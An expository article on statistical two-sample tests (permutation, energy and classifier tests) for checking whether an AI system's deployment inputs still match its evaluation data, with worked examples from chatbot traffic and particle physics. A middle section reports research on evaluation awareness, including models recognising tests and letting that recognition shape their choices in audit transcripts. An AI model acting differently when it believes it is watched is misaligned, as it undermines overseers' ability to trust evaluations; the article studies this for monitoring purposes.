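# Testing whether deployment inputs still match the evaluation data: energy tests, classifier tests and their loss of power in high dimensions

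## What a two-sample test asks and how its power is defined

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections of data could have come from the same probability distribution. Medical researchers use such tests to compare treated with untreated patients, and particle physicists use them to compare real collisions with simulated ones. People who deploy an AI system can use them to check whether the inputs now arriving still resemble those it was evaluated on. The inputs representing the evaluation data form the *reference sample*, and a batch of inputs from real use forms the *deployment sample*.

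The reference sample is drawn from a distribution P and the deployment sample from a distribution Q. An evaluation measures how often the system is right, or produces something harmful, on inputs from P, but the people who rely on the result care about inputs from Q. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions outside the test. That inference needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment inputs, and robustness that carries over to prompts the test did not contain. A two-sample test bears only on whether the inputs are representative. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the deployment distribution part of the claim itself. For example, trials of an automated car on certain roads in certain weather support conclusions about those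 roads in that weather, and broader conclusions need more evidence.

P and Q can differ even when they come from two official parts of one dataset. CLINC is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them "out of scope", meaning the assistant has no function for them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that such requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture.

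For chatbots, Q may not be stable, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a distribution over all possible inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. It is safest to read Q as the process that produced this particular batch, and extending a result to next month's traffic requires a further assumption.

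### Changes that a test on inputs cannot detect

Each input x has a right answer y, such as a diagnosis or a category, and either the distribution of inputs or the relation between inputs and answers can change. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes (p(x) ≠ q(x)), but the right answer to each input stays the same (p(y|x) = q(y|x)). Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of a clinic whose patient demographics shift. Under *concept shift*, the inputs keep their distribution and the right answers change, as when a new medical guideline calls for a different decision about the same patient.

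A pure concept shift leaves the input distributions P and Q identical, so no test on inputs alone can detect it, however large the samples. A test that reports no difference is then correct. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) therefore classes such a shift as unidentifiable without labels from deployment. *Available Guardrails* meets the same limit in trying to repair a system that answers only when it is confident enough. Reweighting the old data by the ratio of new to old input densities cannot help if the densities have not changed. Fresh labels can help. At a shift severity of 5%, they brought the precision of the answers back to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half as many inputs.

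In *label shift*, the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues use the example of flu season. A test on inputs can detect this shift, because more flu patients means more fevers among the inputs.

### Level, p-value and power

A two-sample test starts from the *null hypothesis* that P = Q. An *alternative* is a particular way in which P and Q differ. The tester chooses a *test statistic* T, a number that tends to grow as the two samples grow less alike. The difference in average prompt length would do, though it would miss most things; the energy statistic, built from distances between pairs of inputs, is sensitive to far more. In the definitions that Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, set out, the tester rejects the null hypothesis when T reaches a threshold t_α, which satisfies

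Pr(T ≥ t_α | P = Q) = α.

The *level* α is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Testers fix it in advance, commonly at 5%. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting whenever p ≤ α gives a test of level α.

The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. A p-value of 0.03, for example, does not mean there is a 3% chance that the deployment inputs still match the evaluation data. Lyons (2008), in *Open Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, reminds physicists who make this mistake that the probability of being pregnant, given that one is female, is much smaller than the probability of being female, given that one is pregnant.

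*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given alternative is true:

power = Pr(T ≥ t_α | the alternative) = 1 − β,

where β is the probability of missing the difference. A test has one level but a separate power for every alternative, so "a powerful test" means nothing until somebody names the alternative. Take the virtual assistant again. Suppose a monitor counts out-of-scope requests among 200 reference inputs and 200 deployment inputs and compares the two shares at a level of 5%. The true share behind the reference sample is 6.25%. A normal approximation gives these values:

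| What has really happened in deployment | Power |
|---|---|
| The out-of-scope share has risen to 18.18% | about 96% |
| The out-of-scope share has risen to 8% | about 10% |
| The share is still 6.25%, but every in-scope request has moved from banking to travel | about 5% |

When requests move from banking to travel, the test does no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty. With ten times as many inputs on each side, it would detect the rise to 8% about 58% of the time. The larger samples would not help it detect the move to travel, because the statistic does not depend on what the requests are about.

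Tests used in practice show the same spread in power. Williams (2010), in *How good are your fits?*, generated 100 data sets of 1,000 simulated particle decays each and fitted wrong models to them. One model lacked a component with a 10% share, which made it badly wrong in a small region of the data. Another lacked a component with a 1% share and was slightly wrong everywhere. At the 5% level, the usual test on binned counts rejected the first model an estimated 67% of the time and the second 11% of the time. Algeri (2023), in *Multivariate model assessment without χ2*, applied another standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to 100 observations and rejected one wrong model in 95% of simulations and another in 11%.

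Some tests are guaranteed to have power against all alternatives, but only as the sample size grows without limit. Friedman writes in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* that with finite data this guarantee has "at best limited meaning", because each test is more sensitive to some differences than to others. Algeri adds that even the Neyman–Pearson test, which uses exact knowledge of both distributions, cannot detect some alternatives. A general-purpose test cannot detect those either.

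### The permutation test

To set the threshold, a tester has to know how T behaves when P = Q, and for inputs such as text or images nobody has a formula for that. The permutation test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1935, gets the answer from the data:

1. Compute T on the two samples as they stand.
2. Pool the n reference inputs and the m deployment inputs, and ignore where each came from.
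3. Pick n inputs from the pool at random, label them "reference", label the other m "deployment", and compute T again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B shuffled values of T.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original T, and compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).
6. Reject the null hypothesis if p ≤ α.

If P = Q, every way of dividing the pool was as likely as the observed one. The original T is then equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1 values (ties aside), so it falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of P, the number of variables or the choice of T. A poor choice of T reduces the test's power but does not affect its level.

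Suppose three reference prompts have lengths of 12, 15 and 20 words, three deployment prompts have lengths of 31, 40 and 44, and T is the absolute difference between the average lengths. There are 20 ways to split the six prompts into two labelled groups of three. The observed split and its mirror image give the largest T, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three prompts in each group, this test can never give a smaller p-value, so it cannot reject at the 5% level even though the samples do not overlap.

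The 1s in the formula count the unshuffled data as one of the possible arrangements, so with 99 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Williams leaves out the 1s, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that the version with the 1s is valid, meaning that it falsely rejects no more often than the level allows.

The closer an estimated p-value is to the significance level, the more shuffles the test needs. With B shuffles, the uncertainty of an estimated p-value p is roughly √(p(1 − p)/B). Williams notes that after 100 shuffles, an estimate of 0.5 is uncertain by 0.05, which is too little to change the result at the 5% level, but an estimate of 0.06 is uncertain by 0.02, so a tester working at that level needs more shuffles.

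The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the procedure, strictly speaking, tests *exchangeability*, which means that the pooled data have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If one customer's script sends fifty near-copies of one request, exchangeability fails because the copies are all in the deployment sample until the shuffles scatter them, and the test may reject for that reason alone.

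### Batches and single inputs

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole batch of inputs, while an out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) treat both as hypothesis tests and consider the single-input kind poorly suited to finding distribution shift.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) took standard sets of labelled images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, and removed part of one class from the test data. Removing half the zeros, for instance, lowers their share from about 10% to about 5%. Every remaining image is an ordinary digit from the original collection, so a detector that looks at images one at a time has nothing unusual to flag. Only the mix of digits has changed, and the mix is a property of the batch.

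Such a change can matter a great deal. A pharmacy's assistant might be right about opening hours 99% of the time and about drug doses 80% of the time. If dose questions make up 10% of the evaluation and the rest are about opening hours, the assistant scores 97.1%. If dose questions make up half of what customers ask, it is right only 89.5% of the time, even though the evaluation covered everything they asked about.

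A two-sample test can also miss a single bizarre request among a thousand ordinary ones, because one request barely changes most batch statistics. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot decide whether any given input is in or out of distribution. Stopping individual dangerous requests therefore requires a detector. Dadalto and colleagues combine the two tools by running a detector on a reference batch and a new batch, then applying a two-sample test to the two sets of scores.

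### Why particle physicists needed tests for many variables

Much of the practical work on two-sample tests with many variables comes from particle physics. A detector at an accelerator records each collision, or "event", as a list of measurements, and physicists want to know whether the events agree with theory. If theory supplied an explicit distribution, they could use a *goodness-of-fit test*, which checks whether one sample came from a stated distribution. But Grosso (2023), in *Unbiased detection of data departures from expectations with machine learning*, notes that the expected distribution usually has no closed form, so physicists use a reference sample instead and the problem becomes a two-sample test.

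The conversion works even when a formula exists, because a physicist can draw an artificial sample from the stated distribution and compare it with the data. According to Friedman, a larger artificial sample increases the test's power, but the gains diminish once it is much larger than the real sample. An AI evaluator has no formula for P and usually has a fixed set of test inputs, with no simulator to produce more.

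With one variable, the traditional test divides the range into bins and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. This sum is the χ² (chi-squared) statistic. Binning becomes difficult with many variables. In *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit*, Weisser and Williams (2016) consider a search for a particle that decays into two lighter ones, with 10,000 events and eight measured quantities per event. Ten intervals per quantity would make 10⁸ bins, at least 99.99% of them empty, and Williams warns that sparsely filled bins often exaggerate the significance of a discrepancy. Two intervals per quantity would make 256 bins with about 39 events in each on average, but would hide any difference inside one half of a range.

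Physicists therefore turned to methods without bins in the original variables. Friedman presented one such method in September 2003 at PHYSTAT, a series of meetings on statistics in particle physics. His test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The data remain sparse without bins, and distance-based tests such as the energy test also lose power as the number of variables grows. The subject was still open in June 2023, when PHYSTAT held a two-day online workshop, *2 Sample Testing and Goodness of Fit*, with 252 registered participants.

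The opening slides of PHYSTAT (2023) list checks on whether two experiments agree, whether a fast machine-learned simulation matches a full one, and whether a detector's monitoring data match established norms. The last check is close to the problem of an AI system in deployment. In one of the talks, *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing*, Gretton (2023) compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later set collected to resemble the original. A test with learned features rejected the null hypothesis 75% of the time, which is the test's power against this one alternative at that experiment's sample size.

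## Choosing the evaluation sample, the deployment sample and the hypothesis

A permutation test controls false alarms only for the chosen samples and hypothesis, and poor choices lead to rejections that are correct but useless. Suppose staff at the pharmacy wrote 500 evaluation questions for its assistant, all in full sentences, while customers type "open sunday??" followed by two more fragments. A sensitive test comparing the 500 questions with the first day's messages will reject even if customers ask about exactly the topics the staff thought of, because P and Q differ in punctuation and sentence structure.

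### Benchmark or logged traffic

The reference sample can be the benchmark itself or logged traffic from a period when someone checked that the evaluation covered what users were asking. Comparing deployment inputs with the benchmark shows whether the evaluation inputs look like real use, while comparing them with logged traffic shows whether use has changed since the check. Logged traffic is nearly always better for week-by-week monitoring, because benchmarks tend to differ so much from traffic that a test against them rejects every week, whether or not use has changed.

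Research on *evaluation awareness*, the ability of language models to tell a test from real use, gives an idea of the size of that difference. A model that can sort transcripts into evaluations and deployment is in effect a classifier for the two samples. But many published figures cover only one of the two samples. For example, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

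The 96% alone does not show that the evaluation was easy to recognise. Let a be the rate at which the model raises the possibility of a test during evaluations, and b the rate in real traffic. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is at least |a − b|. If a = 0.96 and b = 0.01, the distance is at least 0.95, and a few transcripts would be enough to tell the samples apart. If b is also 0.96, the model raises the possibility equally often in both samples, so how often it does so does not help distinguish them.

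The same gap affects comparisons between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a different measure for Mythos 5.2, based on the model's internal states. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The audits may have become easier to recognize, or the newer model may be more likely to treat any input as a test.

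Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared its conversations with ChatGPT users to its runs on coding benchmarks, question sets and alignment tests. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 classified each transcript, and monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness.

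| Signal | Rate in evaluations | Rate in real traffic | Total variation distance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector, asked directly, calls the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 0.95 |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | 0.27 |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | 0.76 |

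The last column uses the group of evaluations with the highest rate. Statements about being in an alignment evaluation were up to 1,489 times as common in the alignment tests as in traffic, but they give the weakest bound because most alignment-test transcripts contain no such statement. The detector's verdicts separate the samples almost completely. Even at the detector's lowest detection rate, 98.9%, a permutation test that only counts its verdicts would reject at the 5% level about 96% of the time with five transcripts on each side.

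The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as evaluations came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found weaker but still clear separation in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models to classify 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts from public sources. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random deployment one. Li and colleagues also cite AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents from an earlier benchmark, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025).

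Their collection also shows how samples can differ for uninteresting reasons. Agents working with tools produced 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the deployment transcripts. A test comparing only those two shares would reject the null hypothesis with a p-value of about one in a hundred million.

A test on whole conversations can also reject because the company changed its model, even if users ask what they always asked. When six models judged one another's deployment transcripts, all six rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 the least evaluation-like. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the effect. Comparing only the users' messages excludes the replies, although users still react to them.

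A benchmark can differ from deployment traffic in its tasks or in its surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by taking logs of AISI staff using the coding assistant Claude Code, summarising each session as a task with a language model, and running those tasks again in a simulated environment. When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, the best of them picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But when the simulated tasks offered chances to sabotage safety research, all the models found them more evaluation-like than the real sessions. An evaluator can use the same design by running a sample of real tasks in the evaluation's format and using the result as the reference sample. A rejection is then less likely to be caused by a difference in format.

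A test that clearly separates the evaluation and deployment samples does not show whether the system behaves differently on them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, but that telling a model it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance.

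### Drawing both samples from the logs

With logged traffic, the two samples need the same filters and the same unit, either single messages or whole conversations. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, enterprise traffic and conversations with file attachments, among other things, so their sample represents only the remaining traffic. If a tester used it as a reference but included attachments in the deployment sample, the test would detect the attachments.

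Someone still has to judge whether the evaluation covers the logged requests, by reading a sample of them or checking the system's answers. Suppose the reviewer finds that 4% of requests fall outside the evaluation. If she deletes them from the reference sample only, next week's traffic will contain them again, and a test with a large enough sample will reject because of requests she already knew about. It is better to keep them in both samples and report the 4% separately.

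Old logs can also be a poor reference. Williams and colleagues used past conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt confound that comparison.

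### Repeated users, duplicates and daily cycles

The ordinary permutation test shuffles inputs one by one, as if each were drawn independently from P or Q, but real traffic is rarely independent. Suppose the reference sample contains messages from two pharmacy customers and the deployment sample contains messages from two others. Each customer sends ten messages, either all about drug doses or all about opening hours, with equal probability. The underlying distribution is the same for both samples.

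The two samples contain the same number of dose customers with probability 6/16. In the other 10/16 of cases, one sample of twenty messages has at least ten more dose questions than the other. Shuffling forty separate messages almost never produces such a gap (for 20 against 10, p is about 0.0004). A test with a stated level of 5% therefore rejects a true null hypothesis 62.5% of the time.

Most customers are less single-minded, but the problem remains. If each user sends m messages, and two messages from the same user have correlation ρ in whatever the test measures, the variance of a sample average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, a comparison of averages at the 5% level gives these false alarms:

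| Messages per user | Growth in variance | Actual rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 31% |
| 50 | 15.7 | 62% |

Adding more users does not lower these rates, because the shuffle underestimates the noise by the same factor at every sample size.

The remedy is to shuffle whole users, giving all of a user's messages the same label. In the example with four customers, there are only six ways to choose two for the reference sample, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/6 and the test cannot reject. This is the right outcome, because two customers in each sample provide very little evidence, however many messages they send. With four customers in each sample, there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

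Regular customers may appear in both samples, say in March and in June. The tester can then toss a coin for each of these customers to decide whether to swap their March and June messages.

Near-copies from one script can count as a single unit too. Some teams delete all but one copy, but that changes the hypothesis they are testing. If the script comes to send a third of all requests, the cleaned samples will not reflect that increase, which the team may well want to know about.

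Time creates the same kind of dependence. A deployment sample from one Sunday will differ from a reference month because Sunday inputs differ from those on other days. Sampling whole weeks avoids this. With one week on each side, the tester can swap Monday with Monday, Tuesday with Tuesday and so on, which allows 2⁷ = 128 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 2/128, or about 0.016. If a holiday or a news story affects several days in a row, days are not independent either, and the tester has to shuffle whole weeks. With a single deployment week, the p-value can then reach 0.05 only if there are at least 19 reference weeks, and the older weeks may no longer resemble current use.

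### How large to make the reference sample

Deployment data are often scarce because the tester wants an answer after a day or a week, while reference data from the logs may be plentiful. The variance of a difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of reference inputs and m the number of deployment inputs. Raising n shrinks only the first term. If n starts equal to m, raising it without limit at most halves the variance, which reduces the smallest detectable difference by about 29%. Raising n to five times m already reduces that difference by about 23%.

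The virtual assistant from CLINC shows what this does to power. Suppose the share of out-of-scope requests doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%, and the deployment sample has 200 independent requests. At the 5% level, a normal approximation gives:

| Reference inputs | Power |
|---|---|
| 200 | 57% |
| 400 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| Unlimited | 89% |

Increasing the reference sample from 200 to 1,000 inputs is well worth doing. Beyond that, only more deployment data will raise power much. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, power exceeds 99%.

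A large reference sample also makes the result more repeatable. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (Grosso, Letizia and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the reference sample is much larger than the data sample, its own random fluctuations hardly affect the outcome. If a team reuses a small reference sample every week and that sample happens to contain too few dose questions, every later week will seem to contain too many, and a run of small p-values will look like steady drift. However, a classifier test needs an adjustment for unequal samples, because with five reference inputs for every deployment input, always guessing "reference" is right 83% of the time.

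### A null hypothesis that could be true

The null hypothesis P = Q requires exact equality, which real traffic from two different months almost never satisfies. If the share of out-of-scope requests moves from 6.25% to 6.35%, the change is too small to act on. With 200 requests on each side, a test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of the time, the same rate as if the share had not changed. With a million on each side it rejects about 83% of the time, and with ten million almost always. A busy service can collect that many requests, and the p-value then depends mostly on how much data the team chose to include.

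A *tolerance hypothesis* allows small differences between P and Q. The tester picks a distance D between distributions and a tolerance ε, and tests D(P, Q) ≤ ε against D(P, Q) > ε. Suppose the team accepts a change of up to two percentage points in the out-of-scope share, and has 10,000 requests in each sample. If the share goes from 6.25% to 7.25%, the test of P = Q rejects with p of about 0.005, but the tolerance test does not reject, because the estimated change is within the limit. If the share reaches 9.25%, the change exceeds the limit by one point, and the tolerance test rejects with p of about 0.004.

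The usual permutation test cannot supply these tolerance p-values. When the null hypothesis allows P and Q to differ slightly, the pooled inputs are no longer exchangeable, so shuffling them does not show how the statistic behaves under that hypothesis. The figures above come from standard errors instead.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance test for changes in a model's outputs, a related problem they call behavioural shift auditing. The auditor sends the same prompts to an original model and its current version, and a scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test then compares the two distributions of scores. Because both models get the same prompts, it cannot detect whether users have started asking for different things, but its treatment of tolerance does not depend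 on where the numbers come from.

The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, let b be the original model's score and b′ the current model's. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to give the two models' scores different values. The wealth is then multiplied by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Richter and colleagues define the distance D as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted networks φ. If D is at most ε, the average of the multiplier S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain with any betting strategy. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever rejecting it is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. With ε = 0.02, a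 true distance of 0.01 gives an average multiplier of at most 0.99, while a distance of 0.06 allows one of about 1.04.

With ε = 0, the test was applied to versions of Meta's Llama 3 after fine-tuning had removed the model's safety training. It detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When a model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

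Choosing ε is harder than running the test, because the distance depends on which networks φ the auditor permits, and a value of 0.02 doesn't obviously correspond to any level of harm. The auditor could start by measuring the distance for changes whose importance people already agree on. Richter and colleagues did this for Llama 3 with different sampling settings, for five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks and for an uncensored version. An auditor could then set ε above the distances of the changes she accepts and below that of the uncensored model. For inputs, she could use the distance between ordinary weeks in the logs as the reference.

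To show that inputs still match, a team has to reverse the hypotheses and make "the difference is at least ε" the null hypothesis. In the example where the share rose to 7.25%, an approximate 95% upper limit on the change is 1.6 percentage points, so the team can reject a change of two points or more.

### Allowing for known variation

Physicists distrust exact equality for a different reason. Their reference sample is slightly wrong in ways they know about. A simulation may assume an energy calibration that is accurate only to within 1%, and in a large enough data set that error will show up and look like a discovery. Physicists describe such errors with *nuisance parameters*, quantities that affect the data but are not the subject of the test.

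The New Physics Learning Machine, which Grosso and colleagues compare with classifier tests, is an example of this. Without nuisance parameters, the method compares two descriptions of the data: the reference distribution, and the reference distribution multiplied by e^f(x), with f trained to fit the data. It rejects the reference distribution if the second description fits better by more than chance would explain. To allow for an uncertain calibration, physicists let the calibration vary in both descriptions, with a penalty for moving far from its measured value. If a plausible calibration error explains a discrepancy, adjusting the calibration improves both fits, and the discrepancy mostly cancels out of the comparison.

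The function f can be too rigid or too flexible. Grosso and colleagues drew 50 points from a mixture of two bell curves and tested whether the points came from one standard bell curve. When the alternative allowed any single bell curve, the p-value was 0.68, because the best-fitting curve resembled the standard one. Allowing a mixture of two curves lowered the p-value to 0.05. With 15 curves, the test again failed to detect the difference, because an alternative that flexible can fit the noise in any data set.

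For AI traffic, the calibration can come from the logs. Suppose that in the logs the assistant's out-of-scope share varies around 6.25% from week to week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, because of paydays and holidays. This week it is 8.25% among 2,000 requests. Sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so a test of exact equality against a very large reference sample gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Adding the weekly variation raises the standard deviation to 1.14 points and the p-value to about 0.08. Even an unlimited number of requests this week would only lower the p-value to about 0.046, because more requests do not reduce the variation between weeks.

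If the team knows what causes the variation, it can often match the samples instead, for example by weighting the reference traffic to have the deployment sample's mix of weekdays or languages. The test then responds only to the differences that remain. But the team has to decide in advance which differences to treat as a nuisance and how large they may be. If it lets the mix of topics vary freely, the test will miss the rise in dose questions that made the pharmacy's assistant less accurate.

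## Running an energy test

An energy test compares two samples through the distances between their points. If deployment inputs come from a different distribution than reference inputs, a deployment input and a reference input tend to lie further apart than two inputs from the same sample. The *energy distance* measures the excess:

D(P, Q) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, E is the average, and |X − Y| is the straight-line distance between X and Y. The statistician Gábor Székely introduced energy statistics in lectures in 1984 and 1985 and named them after Newton's potential energy. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, write this quantity as D² and call its square root the energy distance, so two reports on the same data can give different numbers if one uses D² and the other uses D.

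With one variable, D equals 2∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx, where F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of a value of at most x under P and Q. The squared difference is never negative, so the integral is zero only if F and G agree. With several variables, D is the average one-variable energy distance between the projections of P and Q onto a line, taken over all directions of the line and multiplied by a constant that depends only on the number of variables. If P and Q differ, their projections differ along some range of directions, so the average is above zero.

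The proof fails if the tester squares the distances, because the formula then reduces to twice the squared difference between the two means. The samples 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 9, 10 both have a mean of 5.5, so the squared version gives 0, while the energy statistic gives 2.5. Any power of the distance above 0 and below 2 works.

### An example by hand

The sample version replaces the expected distances with averages:

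energy statistic = 2A − B − C.

A is the average distance between a reference point and a deployment point, B is the average distance within the reference sample, and C is the average distance within the deployment sample. B and C include the zero distance from each point to itself.

Suppose four reference questions to the pharmacy's assistant have 6, 7, 9 and 12 words, and four deployment questions have 2, 3, 4 and 8.

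1. The 16 distances between the samples add up to 74, so A = 74/16 = 4.625.
2. The six pairs of reference questions have distances adding up to 20. Each pair counts twice, so B = 40/16 = 2.5.
3. The six pairs of deployment questions have distances adding up to 19, so C = 38/16 = 2.375.
4. The statistic is 9.25 − 2.5 − 2.375 = 4.375.

There are 70 ways to label four of the eight questions "deployment", and the statistic averages 2.02 over all of them. It reaches 4.375 in these cases:

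| Questions labelled "deployment" | Statistic |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | 6.875 |
| 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5.375 |
| 2, 3, 4, 8 (the observed split) | 4.375 |

Swapping the two samples leaves 2A − B − C unchanged, so each row accounts for two of the 70 relabelings. The permutation p-value is 6/70, or about 0.086, so the test does not reject at the 5% level. If the eight-word question had been five words long, the samples would not have overlapped, and the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.029, the smallest possible with four points in each sample.

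The tester can also use the statistic to find which inputs produce a difference. Each deployment question gets a score, which is its average distance to the reference sample minus its average distance to the deployment sample. The two-word question scores 4.25. The eight-word question scores −1.75 because it is closer on average to the reference questions than to the deployment questions. In real traffic, reading the highest-scoring inputs is a good way to start explaining a rejection.

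The value 4.375 is in words, and measuring length in characters would change it. Rizzo and Székely suggest dividing by 2A, which gives a number from 0 to 1, here 0.47. With several variables, units also affect the test's result. If one variable is length in characters and another is a share between 0 and 1, the distances depend almost entirely on length. Zech and Aslan, in *A new test for the multivariate two-sample problem*, recommend subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the pooled data. The pooled mean and standard deviation do not depend on the labels, so the permutation test keeps its level.

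### Electric charges and weighting functions

The physicists Berkan Aslan and Günter Zech developed their own version between 2002 and 2005, starting from electrostatics. Give each of the n reference points a charge of +1/n and each of the m deployment points a charge of −1/m. Like charges repel and opposite charges attract, so the total potential energy is lowest when the two clouds of charge lie on top of each other and cancel out. Aslan and Zech, in *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests*, note that this does not depend on the exact force law of electricity. They allow other functions R(r) that fall as the distance r grows:

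Φ = (1/n²) Σ R(|xᵢ − xⱼ|) + (1/m²) Σ R(|yᵢ − yⱼ|) − (1/nm) Σ R(|xᵢ − yⱼ|).

The first two sums count each pair within a sample once, and the last covers every pair with one point from each sample. Choosing R(r) = −r gives half of 2A − B − C, so Székely's statistic belongs to the same family. Aslan and Zech studied powers 1/r^κ, the logarithm −ln r, and the Gaussian e^(−r²/2s²), whose width s the tester chooses.

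Zech and Aslan prove that only equal distributions reach the minimum by splitting the difference between the two densities into waves of every length. The energy is then a sum of the squared wave heights, each multiplied by a weight that depends on R. For the powers and the logarithm, every weight is positive, so the energy is zero only if the densities are equal. The weights shrink as the waves get shorter, so broad differences contribute more to the energy than fine ones. With a Gaussian, waves much shorter than s contribute almost nothing.

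In *A new class of binning-free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests*, Aslan and Zech measured how the choice of function affects the test's power. They drew 100 points from a flat distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and contaminated it in several ways. The logarithm and the wide Gaussians were best at detecting a steady slope. When 20% of the points came from a narrow bump in the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, a Gaussian with s = 1/8 did better and the two widest Gaussians failed completely. They failed because a Gaussian much wider than the data is almost equal to 1 − r²/2s², which depends on the squared distance. The test then compares little more than the means, and a bump in the middle doesn't move the mean.

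A width that is too small also destroys power, because if no two points lie within a few widths of each other, every term is close to zero however the points are labelled. The median distance between pooled points is a common default and a reasonable start, but it can be far too wide to detect a small cluster of new inputs.

The older χ² test has a similar scale, its bin width, but its bins also have fixed edges. Aslan and Zech used a standard rule that gave 9 bins for 50 points and 12 for 100. The bump fell inside the central bin when there were 9, but was split between two bins when there were 12, and the test lost power. A Gaussian weighting function has no edges, so the location of the bump doesn't matter.

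Zech and Aslan also compared the logarithmic energy test with a nearest-neighbour test, which counts how many points have a nearest neighbour from their own sample. With two variables, 100 points in each sample and a level of 5%, they found these powers:

| How the second distribution differed | Energy test | Nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| Much heavier tails than a bell curve | 86% | 29% |
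| 20% of the points in a tight central clump | 78% | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.6 between the variables, instead of none | 47% | 28% |
| Very weak dependence between the variables | 10% | 5% |

The energy test outperformed the other tests in most of their comparisons, but not all. With four variables and 50 points in each sample, it detected one change in correlations 18% of the time, compared with 26% for the nearest-neighbour test.

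### The same test as maximum mean discrepancy

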